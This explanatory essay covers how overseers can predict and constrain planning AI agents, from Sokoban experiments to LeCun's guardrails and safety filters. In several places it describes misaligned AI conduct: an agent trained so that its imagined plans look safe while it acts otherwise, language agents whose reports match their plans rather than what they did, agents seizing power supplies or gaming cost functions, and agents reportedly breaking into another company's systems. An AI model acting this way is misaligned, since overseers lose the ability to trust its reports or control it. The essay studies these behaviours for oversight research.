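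The theorem assumes that the number of states is finite, that the agent sees the whole state and chooses actions without randomness, and that every state can be reached from every other. Sokoban breaks the last condition, because a box pushed into a corner can never leave it. The DRC agent also has only one goal, to solve the level, so the theorem doesn't explain why DRC learned part of a transition model.

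### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The overseer looks for the value of k at which the agent becomes more likely to press red than green. This works only if δ is below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the buttons would do at least half as well as the best agent, and the overseer would learn nothing from its choices.

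Random choices also make the guarantee weaker. With N attempts, the limit on the error is

√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, this comes to about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't choose at random.

The same limit holds when the agent can't see the whole state. Cifuentes explains why this is less remarkable than it sounds, even though it seems to imply that an agent that sees nothing must understand its surroundings. The goals refer to the hidden states, and the agent isn't penalized for taking a long time. After choosing its first action, it can do as well as possible by moving at random until it has made enough attempts. It only needs to know the odds, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out. The result might not hold if the goals referred to what the agent observes, or if time mattered.

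Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The overseer can ask the robot to choose between slipping on its next attempt and staying upright for several attempts in a row. If the chance of slipping is 30%, three safe attempts in a row (34%) are more likely than a slip, but four (24%) are less likely. From a perfect agent's choices, the overseer could infer that the chance of slipping is between about 28% and 32%. As goals get deeper, this method's error shrinks faster than in the original theorem.

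### Models that are accurate only in places

The theorem's main assumption is that the agent does nearly as well as possible on every goal up to a certain depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that real agents are more uneven. They prove that if an agent without memory or random choices is less than perfect, then for any failure rate below 1, it does worse than that on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. Small weaknesses can add up, so an agent that is 99% as good as the best at each of 100 sub-goals may be only 37% as good at the whole sequence.

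This is consistent with the theorem, which requires a failure rate only for goals up to a chosen depth. But Richens and colleagues point out that even an agent with a high failure rate yields an accurate model if the goals are deep enough, and Lu and colleagues' result makes that harder to use in practice.

Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. For those that pass, the error is at most

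1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.037 for P = 0.5 and 0.007 for P = 0.01, roughly half the earlier bounds. The second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, so the earlier bound eventually becomes tighter. In one comparison at a depth of 100, the new bound was 0.67 percentage points and the earlier one was 5.31.

The overseer must already know a transition's true probability, or have a good estimate of it, to decide whether the transition passes certification. The method can therefore check an agent's model against a trusted simulator, but people can't use it to learn about parts of the world they don't understand. Richens and colleagues had suggested using the original theorem for that purpose, by extracting models from agents that know more than their supervisors.

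Without such a check, an overseer can recover the wrong model. The robot described earlier takes the shortcut although the detour works more often. An overseer who assumes that the robot chooses well will recover a model in which the shortcut works at least as often as the detour. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that whenever an agent does badly on a set of goals, the same behaviour would be good under some false model of the world. The robot's choice of route doesn't show whether it has a false model of the shortcut or has an accurate one and plans badly.

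In a maze with 625 positions, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at transitions that had passed certification, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops on the pen-and-paper task. This suggests that certification can show where an agent is dependable. But the agent planned with an explicit model estimated from random exploration, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a model-free agent.

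### What the agent can anticipate, and what it will pursue

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Bush and colleagues' interventions are better evidence of use, but intervening requires access to the network and a good guess about what it represents.

The recovered model also describes the real environment, to within the error limit, which may differ from what the agent expects. Richens and colleagues offer a variant in which the same questions recover the agent's own model, including its mistakes, if the agent chooses nearly as well as possible according to that model. An overseer could then find out that a robot wrongly expects a wet floor to be safe. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently on it.

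In both versions, the overseer has to know the agent's goal. If the robot is pursuing something other than the task it was given, its choice of button no longer shows which outcome it considers more likely. Planning produces behaviour from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a model, and Richens and colleagues infer the model from behaviour and a goal.

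Suppose two delivery robots have accurate models in which a robot taking the shorter route has a 95% chance of knocking over a vase. An overseer who recovered these models would learn that both robots could anticipate the damage. But the models would be identical even if one robot always took the longer route to protect the vase and the other never did. To tell the robots apart before they set off, the overseer would need to see each one's planned route.

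## An experiment on which agents can be predicted

To measure how much seeing an agent's plan helps predict its actions, Chung and colleagues trained four kinds of Sokoban agent and used a separate network, the predictor, to forecast what each would do. One task was to predict all of the agent's next five moves, and the other was to predict whether the agent would step on a blue tile within five steps. The tile is an extra mark on the board, so an agent can ignore it and still solve the level.

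The predictor always received the current board and the agent's current move. In the "inner-state" approach, it also received part of the computation that produced the move.

| Agent | How it chooses a move | Inner state given to the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Tree search in a learned world model | The most visited rollout |
| Thinker | A learned way of searching a learned world model | All the rollouts |
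| DRC | A recurrent network without a separate world model | The network's hidden state |
| IMPALA | An image network that doesn't plan | The network's final image-processing layer |

MuZero and Thinker are explicit planners, and DRC is an implicit one. IMPALA is a model-free agent that learns a policy and a value estimate from real play.

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) lets the agent learn how to search instead of giving it a fixed rule like MuZero's. Before each real move, the agent usually makes 19 imaginary ones. The world model predicts the result of each imaginary move, and the agent then either continues from the predicted board or resets to the real one. The agent also receives a summary of its rollouts, including the average and best predicted return after each first move. Only real moves earn rewards, so the agent has to learn which imaginary moves help it choose good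 real ones. After 50 million frames, Thinker solved 94.5% of Sokoban levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning method without the model.

Thinker's world model generates images of the predicted boards, so people can watch the agent plan. In one published example, the agent simulated four rollouts in which it pushed different boxes towards targets, then followed the third for its next five moves.

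### What plans and activations reveal

With 50,000 training examples, the predictor got all five moves right in 40% of cases without access to MuZero's plan and 87% with it. If errors were independent, those figures would correspond to 83% and 97% accuracy on each move. MuZero runs a new search after every move and could have changed its plan each time, so it must usually have kept to the plan or changed it in ways the predictor could learn to predict.

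Hidden activations were less useful. They moderately improved forecasts of DRC's moves. Chung and colleagues describe the improvement for IMPALA as moderate in the paper but minimal in their conference slides.

The researchers measured predictions about the blue tile with the F1 score, which penalises both missed events and false alarms. If an agent steps on the tile in 10 cases out of 100, and the predictor flags 12 cases, 8 of them correctly, the score is 2 × 8/(10 + 12) = 0.73. Always answering "no" would score 0. The explicit planners' plans improved these forecasts significantly, while the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not improve them at all.

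For DRC, this may be because the plan that Bush and colleagues decoded from such an agent doesn't determine which of several paths the agent will follow first. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other recurrent agents, whose early activity predicted eventual success better than it predicted particular events, such as being hit by a threat.

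### Running the agent in a simulator

Chung and colleagues also tried forecasting without reading the agent's inner state. They trained a world model of Sokoban, ran copies of DRC and IMPALA in it from the current board, and gave the rollouts to the predictor. With an accurate world model, this worked better than reading the two agents' activations, and even better than reading the explicit planners' plans.

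An agent therefore doesn't have to plan to be predictable. If an overseer has a copy of the policy and an accurate simulator, a model-free agent may be easier to forecast than one that plans. Sokoban suits this method because each move has only one possible result and the board shows the whole state.

The researchers didn't use this method on MuZero or Thinker. Simulating a planner takes more computation because the agent has to plan again at each simulated move. If MuZero ran 50 simulations per move, a five-move forecast would need about 250 predictions for the searches alone.

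### When the world model is poor

In three further tests, the researchers made prediction harder for the world model by using a smaller network, making the environment partly random, or hiding part of the environment's state. Action forecasts based on plans generally held up better than those based on simulation.

Chung and colleagues explain that explicit planners can adapt to an inaccurate model during training, while the other agents have never had to deal with one. Suppose the model loses a box on the second step of a rollout. A DRC agent running in this simulation then receives a board with three boxes instead of four, so its later moves are for a different puzzle. When a planner uses the same model, the mistake also affects its real choice. If the missing box makes a left turn look best, the plan contains a left turn and the planner will probably turn left, so the action is forecast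 correctly even though the predicted board is wrong.

Neither method was consistently more robust for predicting events. Whether an agent reaches the tile depends on both the moves it makes and their effects. If moves sometimes fail by chance, a plan may correctly show that the agent will try to step onto the tile, but not whether it will succeed. The agent also has no reason to keep track of a tile that doesn't affect its reward.

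### Limits of the comparison

MuZero was hard to predict without its plan, so a world model alone doesn't make an agent predictable. The overseer needs access to the plan while the agent is running. To train a predictor like this one, the overseer also needs many records of earlier plans and what the agent did after each.

The four agents differ in their networks and training as well as in whether they plan, so the most reliable comparison is between forecasts for the same agent with and without its inner state. By that comparison, plans were clearly more useful for forecasting than activations, but this was tested in only one game and over five moves, about a tenth of a typical solution.

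The agents were also greedy, meaning they always took the action they rated highest. Agents that choose partly at random, as DreamerV3 does, would be harder to predict exactly.

Training gave none of the agents in the experiment a reason to make their plans misleading. Thinker's imaginary moves earn no reward, and the agent can ignore the world model. If a developer penalised rollouts that crossed the blue tile, but not real moves across it, training could favour an agent that imagines walking around the tile and walks over it anyway. Its rollouts would look safe, and a predictor trained on plans from before the penalty would probably wrongly predict that the agent would avoid the tile.

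Nobody seems to have published a replication, but several studies from 2026 compare the plans of robots and language agents with what they then do.

### Robots that predict their own video

Some robots use a world action model, which predicts the robot's next movements together with video of what its cameras will record. *GreenWAM* (2026) tested one on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The model predicted 16 steps at a time, about one second, and the robot carried out all 16 before the model predicted again. During that second, an overseer who can read the commands knows what the robot will try to do. Replanning after eight steps would halve that time, and in the tests it lowered success in familiar scenes by about 15 percentage points. In those scenes, replanning less often made the robot both easier to predict and more successful.

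The researchers reviewed 20 failures in familiar scenes. In 19 of them, the predicted video had correctly shown the result, such as blocks stacked in the wrong order. An overseer watching the video could have spotted those mistakes, but only about a second before they happened.

The predictions were less reliable when the background, lighting, clutter and table height changed. In 13 of 20 failures in such scenes, the model had misjudged the scene. In some of those 13, the video didn't match what happened, and in others it correctly showed the robot picking up the wrong object. Attempts succeeded 85% of the time with the most accurate videos and 27% with the least accurate.

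An overseer can measure a predicted video's accuracy only after the robot has moved, but errors early in an attempt can help predict failure. *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) compared predicted and real video over the first three rounds of prediction in each attempt. The robot failed in 4.9% of attempts in the quarter with the smallest errors and 21.2% in the quarter with the largest. Stopping every attempt in the worst quarter would therefore mostly interrupt attempts that would have succeeded.

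Checking for mismatches between prediction and reality can also miss failures. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) scored how closely the predictions of two world action models matched reality over whole attempts. Given one successful and one failed attempt, the score would rank the successful one higher 77% of the time for one model and 88% for the other. These figures exclude tasks in which failed attempts had better scores on average. In those tasks, such as turning on a tap, the robot often stalled, and a still scene is easy to predict. An overseer should therefore also check whether the robot is making progress.

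Other systems have the robot make such a comparison itself. In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to check the predicted future against new observations. The robot continues with its plan while the two agree and replans when they differ. On six tasks with a real robot, this raised average success by about 9% and reduced calls to the main model by 74%. A robot that keeps to a valid plan for longer also gives its overseer more notice of what it will do.

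The predicted video may not even match the robot's proposed actions. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) describes a check that infers the robot's movements from the video and compares them with those actions. If they match, the video shows the movement the robot is about to make, but that movement may still have a different effect from the one shown.

### Plans written in words

Language agents, which work by writing text and using software tools, often state a plan before they start, but they can then do something else. MuZero's plan, by contrast, comes from the search that chooses its move.

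In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on web browsing, programming and a text-based household game. They counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out every step the researchers could check, in order, even if it took other actions in between. Depending on the model and the test, agents followed between 12% and 68% of their plans. They followed longer plans less often. On one web-browsing test, DeepSeek-V4 followed 69% of plans with four or five steps but only 25% of those with more than ten.

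The researchers then used software to make the agents follow their plans as intended. The success rate rose from 48% to 92% in the household game and from 36% to 44% on the programming test. Holding an agent to its plan can therefore make it more capable as well as easier to predict, although it won't help if the plan is bad.

In everyday programming work, agents also leave parts of their plans undone. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 2,646 real sessions in which an agent had stated a plan, and found that the agent abandoned 27.7% of the steps on average. This figure is approximate. The method sorted actions into six broad types, so it could count editing the wrong file as carrying out the plan, but about a fifth of the planned steps it identified in a hand-checked sample were not actually in the agent's text.

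Even an agent that keeps to its plan does much that the plan leaves out. The typical session had about six planned steps and 59 actions. The agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. When an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the actions it had taken. An overseer who checked the report against the plan, but not against the log of actions, could easily miss the change.

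An overseer with access to the network can instead look for the next action in its activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes on the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, much as Chung and colleagues had used DRC's. The best probe identified the next action 41.5% of the time from activations before the model had written out its reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five or more actions, however, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative.

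General forecasts can be accurate much earlier than exact ones. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that before a model wrote any reasoning, probes could predict with over 90% accuracy whether it would use a tool. *SPORK* (2026) made a model name its next tool almost immediately. On the GAIA test, this early guess matched the tool the model later chose 98.3% of the time, but matched the exact instructions for the tool only 7.6% of the time. The match rate for instructions rose to 61% once the model had done 80% of its reasoning and to 97.5% at the end. An overseer might therefore know early that an agent will run a command, but not learn which files the command will delete until the agent has almost finished reasoning.

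A model's preference among specific actions can also change as it reasons. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the preferred action changed six times on average before the model settled on one, usually about halfway through its reasoning. Even when the model's confidence in an action was above 90%, it later switched 9% of the time.

### How well people predict machines

Chung and colleagues' predictor was a network trained on thousands of examples, but many overseers are people with much less practice. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) asked 119 students to predict whether a simulated spacecraft would land safely between two flags. The students first played the landing game themselves. They then watched the first 50% to 75% of each of 40 landings, half flown by a person and half by an AI system, before predicting its outcome. The researchers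 chose landings so that the human and AI attempts succeeded equally often.

When the students knew who was flying, they correctly predicted 70% of the person's successful landings and 66% of the failures. For the AI system, the figures were 62% and 54%. Since 60% of the landings were successful, the students were right about the AI system roughly 59% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always guessed "success". They also predicted the person better than the AI system when they didn't know who was flying, so the difference probably came from how the AI system flew. People tended to steady the craft above the landing area and then descend, while the AI system often came down outside the flags and slid between them.

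The students didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI system. Those who had landed more often during practice expected to make better predictions, but didn't. Experience doing a task may therefore make overseers more confident without making their forecasts more accurate.

People may predict others badly because they expect them to have familiar motives. In *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others’ behavior*, participants correctly predicted the choices of players with human motives, such as greed, 74.5% of the time. They correctly predicted the choices of players with artificial motives only 42.4% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

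Neither study gave participants a plan to read. A next experiment could show people MuZero's most visited rollout, or a spacecraft's intended path, and test whether their predictions improve as much as the network's did.

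## LeCun's proposal for agents that plan under built-in constraints

A readable plan helps an overseer only if someone checks it in time. Yann LeCun, who proposed the architecture behind V-JEPA 2, wants the agent's own planner to do the checking. In his design, called objective-driven AI, a world model predicts the outcome of each possible plan, and cost functions score those outcomes. The agent then carries out the plan with the lowest score among those that respect a set of fixed limits, or guardrails.

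In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed an agent with an "intrinsic cost", a function that measures the agent's discomfort at each moment. Designers write this function, and training can't alter it. A second function, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded rules among the things the intrinsic cost would count. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) distinguished the guardrails, which never change, from the task cost, which measures how far the predicted result is from the goal.

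As a constrained minimisation, the agent looks for the actions a₀, …, a_T₋₁ that

minimise C(s_T)

subject to sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) and Gᵢ(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every guardrail i and every step t.

Here f is the world model, C is the task cost, and Gᵢ is positive when a state breaks guardrail i. As LeCun points out, this is model-predictive control.

### A cup and a person in the way

Suppose a robot has to put a cup of hot coffee on a table, and a person is standing on the direct route. The task cost is how far the cup is from its place on the table after four seconds. The guardrail requires the gripper to stay at least 50 cm from the person, so G is 50 minus the predicted distance between them in centimetres.

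| Plan | Task cost | Closest approach to the person | Largest G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0 | 20 cm | 30 |
| Around the person | 10 | 70 cm | −20 |
| Wait | 60 | 90 cm | −40 |

The straight route has the lowest task cost but violates the guardrail, so the robot goes around the person. The guardrail has to cover every step, because by the end of the straight route the gripper may be a metre past the person. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner scores only the end of a rollout, so it would not detect the danger.

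LeCun's slides show the guardrails as costs that the agent minimises together with the task cost, not as strict constraints. If each centimetre inside the 50 cm limit adds 0.2 to the cost, the straight route costs 0 + 30 × 0.2 = 6, less than the detour's 10, so the robot goes straight. If each centimetre adds 1, the straight route costs 30 and the robot takes the detour. But if a chair then lengthens the detour and raises its cost to 40, the robot goes straight. A strict constraint would rule out the straight route however long the detour became.

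A strict constraint can rule out every plan. If the person steps to within 30 cm of the gripper, all plans, including standing still, break the limit at first, so the formula has no solution. Designers need another rule for such cases.

The person may also move unpredictably. LeCun proposes that the world model generate several plausible futures, so that the agent can plan for the average or for the worst of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the person reaches out, reducing the detour's closest approach from 70 cm to 30 cm. The average is 66 cm, so the detour keeps enough distance on average but not in the worst case. A robot that plans for the worst case will wait if waiting keeps enough distance in both futures, so it might wait for a very long time in a busy kitchen.

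For longer tasks, LeCun wants agents to plan at several levels, with guardrails at each. In his example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level sets the airport as a subgoal to reduce the distance to Paris. Lower levels work out how to get down to the street and find a taxi. An overseer could read such subgoals more easily than motor commands. But higher levels can leave things out, as H-JEPA's higher levels did with the randomly moving dot, and a guardrail can't protect a person who is missing from the predicted state.

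### Why LeCun calls such an agent controllable

LeCun contrasts his design with large language models, whose developers shape their behaviour mainly through further training. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design", not by fine-tuning. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he explains that trainers can cover common questions but will always miss others. A planner can search for a solution to a new situation, and a guardrail would apply to that search too.

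LeCun also argues that acting without predicting the consequences "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In his Harvard lecture, he recommends planning instead of reinforcement learning, which he would use only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted. Unlike DreamerV3, an agent built this way would have a plan each time it acted, which an overseer could check.

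His argument that errors accumulate in a language model's answers is weaker. If the model has a probability e of making a fatal mistake with each token, or piece of text, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. This formula assumes that the model can't correct its mistakes, and it would apply equally to the rollouts of his own planner. LeCun himself said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI can already prove mathematical theorems, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), and a proof needs a long chain of correct steps.

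The case for guardrails doesn't depend on that formula. If the search strictly enforces the guardrails, the agent will never choose a plan that it predicts will break one. Whether this makes the agent safe depends on what the costs and guardrails measure and how accurate the predictions are.

### What should the costs measure?

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes concentrates on the first of these. He accepts that the 2022 architecture might lead to a controllable agent, but only if someone works out what to put in the intrinsic cost.

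The built-in drives LeCun suggests include hunger, pain and curiosity. If a low battery counts as hunger, an agent that expects people to leave it uncharged has a reason to take control of its own power supply. Byrnes argues that removing these three drives wouldn't be enough, because an agent with almost any goal, even designing a better solar cell, can pursue that goal better if it stays switched on and gains resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

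The 2022 paper also suggests terms for kindness, such as a lower cost when people nearby are happy. It doesn't explain how to compute them. Byrnes guesses that people might rate video frames from 1 to 10 for signs of joy, praise or pain, and that designers might train a network to reproduce the ratings and freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. An agent could get excellent scores by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin, or by making films with odd textures that fool the network. The critic could also misjudge plans unlike anything in its training data. The more widely the planner searches, the more likely it is to find such errors.

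These examples involve an agent far more capable than the robots described so far, and LeCun may have had a different implementation in mind. But the Doom controller that made fireballs disappear did something similar on a small scale. Freezing the cost function stops the agent from rewriting it but also preserves any mistakes in it.

The guardrails in LeCun's later lectures avoid part of the problem, since a rule to keep 50 cm away doesn't require a definition of kindness. But a list of such rules covers only the harms someone thought to include, so the robot could obey the distance rule and still knock over a vase.

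LeCun regards this as an engineering problem. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compared the task to making aircraft safe through careful design and regulation. He said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Engineers could add guardrails as they discover new kinds of failure. He has also argued that people wrongly assume intelligence brings a desire to dominate. Byrnes's argument doesn't rely on that assumption, because the agent would seek control only as a means to its other goals.

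The comparison with aircraft works best for parts that engineers understand well, such as a limit on a motor's force. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may come with stated conditions under which it is valid, while a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalises.

LeCun's explanation of a security incident shows how hard it can be to write a complete objective. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Better sandboxes might well have prevented the attack, but if the agents did only what people asked, their instructions must have failed to rule out breaking into another company's systems.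 To avoid this, an objective-driven agent would have needed a guardrail against break-ins and a world model that could recognise one.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might answer Byrnes's objections. H-JEPA here means LeCun's original hierarchical design, not the 2026 system.

### When the model misses a violation

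Even a well-written guardrail stops only the violations that the world model predicts. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans, of which 100 would bring the gripper too close to the person, and the model correctly predicts 98% of these violations. On average, two dangerous plans will pass the check. If the model's misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If the dangerous plans are all shortcuts with lower task costs than the safe plans, the planner will choose a dangerous plan whenever one passes. A check that catches 98% of dangerous plans may therefore give very little protection against a planner that searches for the lowest task cost.

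This is model exploitation, and the exploitability theorem implies that an imperfect model is unlikely to rank every policy safely. Further training may also change what a fixed guardrail does. If the guardrail reads the latent state and training changes how that state represents a person, it may no longer respond when someone is close. Designers would have to freeze the encoder too, or retest the guardrail after each update.

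Several experiments have added such constraints to learned world models. They test whether an agent can obey a safety rule people have already specified, so they provide evidence about the accuracy of the predictions but don't address Byrnes's question of which cost functions to write.

### SafeDreamer

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a safety cost to a Dreamer agent and cites LeCun's 2022 design as an earlier proposal to combine a world model with costs. The agent's world model learns to predict both reward and safety cost. One version of the agent plans before each action with a constrained form of the cross-entropy method.

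The planner tries random action sequences as well as some from a policy that has learned to seek reward. It scales each rollout's predicted cost up to the length of a full episode. For example, with 15-step rollouts and 1,000-step episodes, a predicted cost of 0.015 becomes 1 and 0.06 becomes 4. If the limit is 2, only the sequence with the lower cost passes.

When enough sequences stay within the limit, the planner keeps those with the highest predicted reward. When too few do, it ignores reward and keeps the sequences with the lowest predicted cost, even if they exceed the limit. The robot with a person 30 cm from its gripper can therefore still choose an action, but it may choose one that it predicts will break the limit.

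Another version trains a policy in imagination to earn reward while keeping the cost low, so nothing checks a proposed action against the limit before the agent acts. LeCun's argument applies only to the planning version.

On Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards, Huang and colleagues report "nearly zero-cost performance", including when the agent had only camera images. Earlier methods often broke very strict limits, or obeyed them but failed at the task. The result is good evidence that planning in a learned model can enforce a simple, measurable rule in the kind of environment where the model was trained.

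An average cost near zero can still include occasional accidents. If each unsafe step counts as 1, for instance, an average of 0.5 per 1,000-step episode would mean one unsafe step in every 2,000. SafeDreamer also learned what was unsafe from costs it received while acting in the simulator. A robot that learned the same way in a kitchen might have to spill the coffee or hit someone before it learned that doing so was unsafe.

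### Safety filters on real robots

A latent safety filter lets another policy, or a person with a joystick, choose task actions and intervenes only when an action looks dangerous. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced the method for failures that are easy to see but hard to describe in equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

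The filter uses a classifier ℓ that is positive when a latent state looks safe and negative when it shows a failure. From this, it learns a safety value V that also takes the future into account. Without discounting, the rule is

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. Suppose a cup stands near the edge of a table with ℓ = 1. Pushing it further leads to a state with V = −1, and pulling it back leads to one with V = 0.6. The current value is the smaller of 1 and 0.6, so the robot can still avoid a fall. If the policy proposes to push, the filter sees the −1 and pulls the cup back instead. A cup already sliding too fast to catch would have V = −1 even while it was still upright on the table.

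*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how this can go wrong in unfamiliar situations. In one example, a simulated car has to avoid two regions, one of which it never entered in the training data. The world model predicted that if the car drove into that region, it would suddenly appear somewhere safe. A filter based on this prediction would let the car drive in. An overseer looking at a decoded picture of the prediction wouldn't see the problem either, because the car's predicted position looks ordinary.

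Their remedy, UNISafe, treats uncertainty as a kind of failure. The disagreement within an ensemble gives an uncertainty u. The filter replaces ℓ with

min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)},

where ε is the highest uncertainty it accepts and κ is a positive scaling factor. If ℓ = 0.8, u = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and κ = 1, the result is −0.4, so the filter avoids a state that the classifier considers safe. The disagreement has to be about the step from one state to the next. The predicted state alone can look familiar even when the step that led to it was impossible, as with the car.

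To set the threshold ε, Seo and colleagues measured the uncertainty on recordings kept out of training. The method limits false alarms by guaranteeing that the uncertainty will fall below ε on at least a chosen share of familiar steps, such as 95%. It can't guarantee that the uncertainty will rise above ε on unfamiliar steps, so it may miss some dangers, because there are no recordings of situations that nobody foresaw.

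The researchers tested UNISafe on three vision-based tasks, in simulation and on a real robot arm. In one, a person controlled the arm in a game of Jenga, where most of the ways the tower could fall were missing from the training data. They report that the filter detected danger early and steered the arm back to safe, familiar actions. The filter depends on such actions being available, and a robot that starts in a completely unfamiliar room may have none. A filter that avoids everything uncertain may also stop a robot from doing harmless new tasks.

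LeCun also wants future systems to predict how reliable their predictions are. In his conversation with Manyika, he suggests using this to guide curiosity. If an agent is unsure what an action will do, it should try it and learn from the result, as babies do when they drop toys from a highchair. UNISafe instead avoids actions whose results are uncertain. An agent could do both by exploring only where mistakes are harmless, but it would need a reliable way to recognise such places.

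*AnySafe* (2025) makes the filter's constraint easier to change. A user supplies a picture of a situation to avoid, and the filter adapts to it while the robot is running. A picture of spilled coffee is easier to provide than a formula for spilling. But a constraint that users can change lacks the permanence LeCun wants for guardrails, and users can still only supply pictures of failures they have imagined.

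### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

A beginner playing chess against a strong program can be confident that the program will win but can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is for authors to portray minds smarter than their own.

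Guardrails suit this situation fairly well because they limit outcomes rather than individual movements. If the world model is accurate, an overseer can know that the coffee will reach the table and that the gripper will stay at least 50 cm from everyone, without knowing the route. The overseer can predict much less about anything the cost functions don't cover. A more capable planner will find more ways to reach the table, including some that no designer considered.

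Displaying an agent's plan helps people predict its moves, as Chung and colleagues' experiment with MuZero showed, but the experiment did not test whether people understood the purpose of those moves. A beginner who is shown a grandmaster's next five moves can predict them perfectly and may still not understand what they achieve. LeCun expects people to direct systems cleverer than themselves, much as a professor directs a doctoral student. A professor who can't follow the student's work can still reject a bad result, but may notice a harmful method too late. The experiments with SafeDreamer and the safety filters did not test whether people would notice such methods in time, because the failures involved were easy to recognise.

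### A world model without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, recommends almost the opposite design. In a 2025 paper, he and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty, so the system wouldn't rely on a single theory when several fit the evidence.

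Suppose the robot with the coffee has two theories about what the person will do. Under the first, which has a probability of 90%, the person will stand still, and the chance of a burn on a given route is 0.1%. Under the second, which has a probability of 10%, the person will reach for the cup, and the chance is 29%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report a risk of 0.1%. Averaging the two by their probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 29%, or about 3%.

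Bengio and his colleagues suggest using such a system as a guardrail for other AI agents, where it would block any action whose estimated probability of harm was too high. This resembles LeCun's check on predicted states, except that the model making the prediction has no task of its own that could bias it toward underestimating risk. However, an agent that proposes thousands of actions until one passes will still tend to find the model's mistakes. Anyone could also turn a purely predictive system back into a planner by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal.

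### Proving that a plan is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, proposes three components: a world model, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. Such a proof can cover every future the model allows, not only those that LeCun's planner would generate and check.

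Suppose the gripper moves at no more than 0.5 metres per second, a person's hand moves at no more than 1.5, and the robot checks the distance between them every quarter of a second. The gap can shrink by at most (0.5 + 1.5) × 0.25 = 0.5 metres between checks. If it starts at 1 metre, it can't fall below 0.5 metres before the next check, so the robot doesn't have to guess whether the person will reach for the cup.

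But if the person trips and a hand moves at 3 metres per second, the gap can shrink to 12.5 cm. The proof is still valid for the model, but the model is wrong about the person's movement. Verification also can't show whether the specification should have mentioned the vase.

For agents in open-ended environments, this is still at the research stage. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed it in 2024 with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Researchers have proved safety properties of small neural networks that take in a few distances, speeds and angles and advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. A robot in a home would need a model that also reliably bounds how children, pets and spilled coffee can move.
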